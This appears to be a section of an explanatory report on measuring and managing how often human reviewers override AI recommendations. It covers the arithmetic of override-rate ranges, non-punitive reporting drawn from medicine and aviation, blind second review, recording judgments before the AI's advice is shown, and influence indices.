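A monthly maximum can make reviewers hold back overrides near the end of the month, but a range can also push them to make more. Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases a month and has to override between 50 and 150. If it has made 44 overrides by the 29th, it needs six more and will probably look for cases where nobody will complain about an override.

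A team can also reach the minimum while ignoring most of the people its decisions affect. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Suppose an AI recommends interviewing 20 of 100 applicants and rejecting the other 80. A manager who reads the 20 files, turns down five and clicks through the 80 rejections has an override rate of 5%. This meets a 5% minimum without the manager properly reviewing any of the 80 applicants the AI recommended rejecting. Separate override rates for interview and rejection recommendations would reveal this.

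### When the AI gets better but the range stays the same

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Reviewers can meet a 5% minimum override rate by catching half of its errors, without overriding any correct recommendations. Then a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, or one in every 100. The reviewers still have to make five overrides per 100 cases, so at least four of them must be wrong. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made one wrong decision.

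In general, if L is the lower limit, U the upper limit and e the AI's error rate, then

wrong overrides ≥ L − e

missed errors ≥ e − U

The first line matters when the AI is better than the range allows for, and the second when it is worse. For a range of 5 to 15 percent, the smallest possible numbers per 100 cases are:

| AI's error rate | Wrong overrides forced by the range | Missed errors forced by the range |
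|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | 0 |

These are minimums for perfect reviewers, and real reviewers would do worse. The range avoids forcing mistakes only while the AI's error rate is within it.

A range that suits one version of an AI can be wrong for the next. Suppose good reviewers catch at least 80% of errors and wrongly override at most 2% of correct recommendations. If the first version is wrong in 10% of cases, their override rate should be between 8% and about 12%. If the next version is wrong in 1% of cases, the rate should be between 0.8% and about 3%. An override rate of 5% would be suspiciously low with the first version and suspiciously high with the next.

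Hardyman and Austin recommend that agencies retest a prison scoring system every three to five years, but the 5 to 15 percent range in their guide is the same as it was in 2003. AI developers may release several versions of a model in a year. An organization could recalculate the range after each release, but it would first have to estimate the new version's error rate by independently checking a sample of recommendations. If that sample came from cases its staff had reviewed, it would also show how many errors they had missed, which is more useful than knowing whether their override rate was in the range.

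### Asking questions in both directions

Unlike a maximum, a range requires a manager to ask about teams that override very little as well as those that override a lot. Under a maximum of 15%, nobody would look into Team A or Team B, which both have override rates of 4%. Under a range of 5% to 15%, the manager would look into both and, by reading a sample of accepted cases, find that only Team B has a serious problem.

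To avoid a penalty for falling below 5%, each team would need ten more overrides per 1,000 cases. Team A had missed only four errors, so at least six of its new overrides would be wrong. Even if it found all four errors, it would make 10 wrong decisions instead of 8. Team B had missed 168 errors, so all ten of its new overrides could be correct, but it would still make at least 166 wrong decisions, down from 176. Both dashboards would show an acceptable 5%, even though the careful team had become less accurate and the careless one had improved only slightly at best.

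A high override rate may come from the software or the rules rather than the staff. Hardyman and Austin list high override rates among the reasons prison agencies have reassessed their scoring systems. In New Mexico, investigating the 76% would have led to the rules on health care, and investigating the 2% might have led to the approval process.

An inquiry can feel like a penalty, as the monthly meetings did to some child-welfare workers in Allegheny County. If every override rate below 5% leads to a week of meetings, reviewers will override a few extra AI recommendations to avoid them.

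## How can an organization use the rate without making it a target?

If an inquiry's findings can't be used against reviewers, they have no reason to make unnecessary overrides to avoid one. An organization that offers this protection can keep counting overrides and collect other information to interpret the count. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from medicine and aviation, because nobody seems to have tested these measures on an override rate.

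### Keep the rate out of appraisals

The simplest way to reduce pressure on reviewers is to leave their individual override rates out of appraisals and bonuses. Override rates should also stay out of contracts with the AI's vendor, because a vendor that earns more when customers override less has a reason to make overriding difficult. The organization can send the figures to a unit that doesn't own the automation budget, such as internal audit, because a manager who promised savings from the software is likely to welcome any fall in the rate.

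Radiologists have tried something similar with error reports. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, 40 radiologists scored one another's work and reported discrepancies in only 1% of cases. Jennifer Broder, who ran quality, knew this was too low because she kept finding mistakes of her own that nobody had pointed out. She said people skipped cases with serious errors to avoid giving a colleague a poor score (RSNA, *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review*, 2018). In April 2017 the department dropped the scores, made reports anonymous and stopped using them to evaluate performance. Reported discrepancies rose from 64 in the ten months before the change to 488 in the ten months after.

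The increase presumably doesn't mean that the radiologists were making seven times as many mistakes. The protection may not explain all of it, though, because the department also began collecting examples of good work and changed its case conferences. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020) concludes that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown scored peer review to be a valid measure of radiologists' performance.

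Aviation has protected error reports for longer. US pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes the names, and the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, as long as it was inadvertent and they had a clean record for the previous five years.

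Denmark introduced a confidential, non-punitive system for reporting flight safety problems in August 2001, and reports rose by more than 75% over two years, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law that created the system also made reporting compulsory, which must account for some of the rise. In the Netherlands, FlightGlobal reported that air traffic controllers filed half as many incident reports after police prosecuted three of their colleagues over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's airport.

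These cases are good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting mistakes, but weaker evidence about overrides, because a reviewer who disagrees with an AI isn't admitting a mistake. The closest parallel is the underwriter who accepts a refusal and then has a colleague issue the card by hand. If that underwriter had less to fear, they could record the override instead.

Staff may not believe managers who promise not to judge them by the rate. In Allegheny County, workers inferred a limit on overrides from the tone of monthly meetings. Reporting rates by type of case, without names, would help, although members of a three-person team could still guess each person's part in the figures.

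An organization still has to deal with careless or incompetent reviewers. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes how a children's hospital at Stanford does this through a separate process. The hospital's specialist committees review about 207 cases a year to find out what went wrong, without attributing errors to individuals. Other panels handle concerns about one person's competence or behavior, in about ten cases a year.

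### Make agreeing and disagreeing equally demanding

Even without a target, an override takes more effort than an acceptance if only overrides need a written reason. Suppose a reason takes three minutes to write. If reviewers must also give reasons for a random 5% of acceptances, an override still takes 2 minutes 51 seconds longer on average. Requiring reasons for a random 10% of all decisions, whether overrides or acceptances, removes the difference. For a team with 1,000 cases a month, that means 100 reasons and five hours of work. The software should prompt for a reason only after the decision is final, so that reviewers can't avoid writing one by changing their decision.

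The drawback is that the organization loses the reasons for 90% of its overrides, which engineers could have used to improve the model. If it needs a reason for every override, for example because of a legal requirement, it can ask for reasons on a larger share of acceptances, but requiring them for every acceptance too would take 50 hours a month. Either way, reviewers will start writing stock phrases if they think nobody reads their reasons.

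An employer can also promise not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith on the information available, even if it turns out to be wrong. The employer could borrow exceptions from the FAA, such as those for deliberate violations and crimes. The promise should also cover good-faith acceptances, or reviewers will have a reason to override whenever they are unsure. But it can't bind a jury, so a doctor may still fear a lawsuit.

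Putting all the responsibility on the reviewer doesn't seem to improve decisions. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave ten written cases to 96 physicians in four groups of 24. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's advice and could then change their minds.

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
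|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 59% |
| They bore all of it | 60% |
| They shared it equally | 50% |
| A reminder whenever they and the AI disagreed | 72% |

The drop to 50% could be chance, but the rise to 72% probably isn't. Physicians in the last two groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than the others, yet one of the two groups was far more accurate. A reminder that appears only when people disagree with the AI could also discourage overrides. It presumably did no harm here because ChatGPT was right more often than the physicians. Liu and Wu caution that people may come to ignore such reminders.

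### Have a second person judge a sample

Even when reviewers record their overrides honestly, the records don't show the errors they missed. To find those, a second person has to review some accepted cases as well as overridden ones, without knowing who decided what.

Even with the names hidden, a second reviewer who sees the answers on file can tell whether a case was overridden, because an overridden case has two answers and an accepted case has one. It is better to give the second reviewer only the original file, let them decide, and then compare the results. A third person can settle any differences.

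The source of an opinion affects how people check it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

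With the two teams from the first example, a sample of 100 accepted cases would contain about 0.4 missed errors for Team A and 17.5 for Team B. If the second reviewer also checks all 40 of Team B's overrides and finds 32 correct, the manager can estimate h, the share of errors the team catches:

Missed errors = 960 × 17.5% = 168

h = 32 / (32 + 168) = 16%

With a sample of only 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 25%, but any figure in that range is alarming. At five minutes a file, the check takes less than 12 hours.

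About two times out of three, Team A's sample would contain no errors. In that case, the manager could be fairly confident that the team had missed fewer than about 30 errors that month, but couldn't tell whether it had missed four or 20. Combining several months of samples would narrow the range.

A second reviewer can also be wrong. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. If Team B's second reviewer had the same training as the team and overlooked half of the errors the team missed, correcting for this would raise the estimate of h from 16% to 28%. A reviewer from another office or profession might overlook fewer of those errors. The organization can also plant test cases with known answers among the real ones, though reviewers may learn to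 recognize them.

Real outcomes are better evidence than a second opinion, but they may come late or never. A bank can check its second reviewers' approvals against repayments a year or two later, but it can't check most of their refusals.

### Record the reviewer's judgment first

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. In a study that Hall (2026) reports on in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, radiologists read 60 mammograms. Where the AI had missed something, radiologists without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those with it, meaning they found more of the cancers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave AI advice more weight under time pressure.

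The software can instead ask for a provisional decision, then show the recommendation and let the reviewer change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds after seeing its answer, and they took about as long as the radiologists who saw it from the start.

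In a later trial with 70 doctors, judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis may have taken longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who judged first spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. This difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't fully followed the instructions.

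Judging first didn't make these doctors more accurate. They scored 82% overall, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's output first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's output first scored about 9% higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that made doctors rely on it less could easily have lowered their scores. Recording a first judgment should help most where reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

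The reviewer's opinion can influence the AI too. In a sample of cases from the same trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time otherwise. The software should therefore produce its recommendation before it receives the reviewer's.

A reviewer with a quota of 120 cases an hour has no time for a real first judgment and will probably type whatever is quickest. An organization that can't spare the time for one in every case could ask for it in a random tenth of them. This wouldn't protect the other nine-tenths from the AI's influence, but it would show how strong that influence is.

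### Measure influence as well as agreement

A first judgment makes it possible to tell a reviewer who already agreed with the AI from one who gave in to it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, classify each yes-or-no decision by whether the first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. This gives eight patterns, four of which begin with a disagreement:

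| First judgment | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer made a correct override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the reviewer |

The first row divided by the sum of the first two rows is the share of good advice that reviewers accepted when they needed it. The third row divided by the sum of the last two is the share of bad advice that they resisted after starting with the right answer. An organization should want both shares to be high, whatever the override rate.

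Campagner and colleagues also propose an "influence index". It measures how much closer reviewers' answers move to the AI's after they see its advice, allowing for agreement by chance. They applied their measures to four medical studies, two of which had almost the same agreement rate:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Cases in which doctors changed their answer | 6% | 24% |
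| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The AI had almost no effect on the radiologists reading knee scans, who tended to keep their first answer even when it was wrong and the AI was right. The orthopedists reading X-rays changed their answers four times as often, and their accuracy improved. However, the X-ray study included only seven doctors and 12 images.

All four studies used cases with known answers. In ordinary work, an organization can calculate the influence index without knowing who was right, but the index alone doesn't show whether the AI's influence was good or bad. The organization needs second reviews or real outcomes to fill in the table of patterns.

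These measures can become targets too. If a company rewarded a high influence index, a reviewer could deliberately enter a wrong first answer and then switch to the AI's. If it rewarded a low one, the reviewer could look at the recommendation on a colleague's screen and enter it as their own first answer.

### "Without a target, nothing changes"

Radiologists have made changes without being scored, though a manager may object that people ignore a number with no consequences. When another radiology practice replaced its scores with a learning program, improvement projects rose from 5 to 61, according to *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*. Submissions rose from 3 to 36 a month, although the new program accepted any "learning opportunity" and the old one counted only discrepancies.

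The organization can require an inquiry whenever the rate moves, instead of requiring a particular rate. The Stanford hospital's committees work similarly. Events the hospital has specified in advance, along with incident reports and complaints, trigger a review, and the committees adopt about 29 local improvement plans a year. For an override rate, the rule could specify who reads the files, set a deadline, and require a written decision to fix the model, change a policy, train staff or do nothing.

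The trigger for an inquiry has to allow for chance. With 1,000 cases a month and a usual override rate of 4%, a team's rate will stay between about 2.8% and 5.2% in roughly 19 months out of 20. If a company with ten such teams opened an inquiry whenever a team's rate fell outside that range, it would have about one false alarm every two months. Widening the range to about 2.1% to 5.9% would make false alarms rare, but the company would also miss more real changes.

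Even the narrower limits would miss the faulty update in the earlier example, which raised Team B's rate only from 4% to 4.6%. The organization therefore needs to review a sample of accepted cases every month, whether or not the rate has changed. It can hold managers accountable for completing that review and acting on the results, though auditors with a quota of files can also rush through them.

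If the organization wants to pay for performance, it can reward correct decisions rather than agreement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice and improved their results. The experiments used tasks with known answers. If an organization can check decisions only against a second reviewer's opinion, the same bonus would reward people for guessing what that reviewer thinks.
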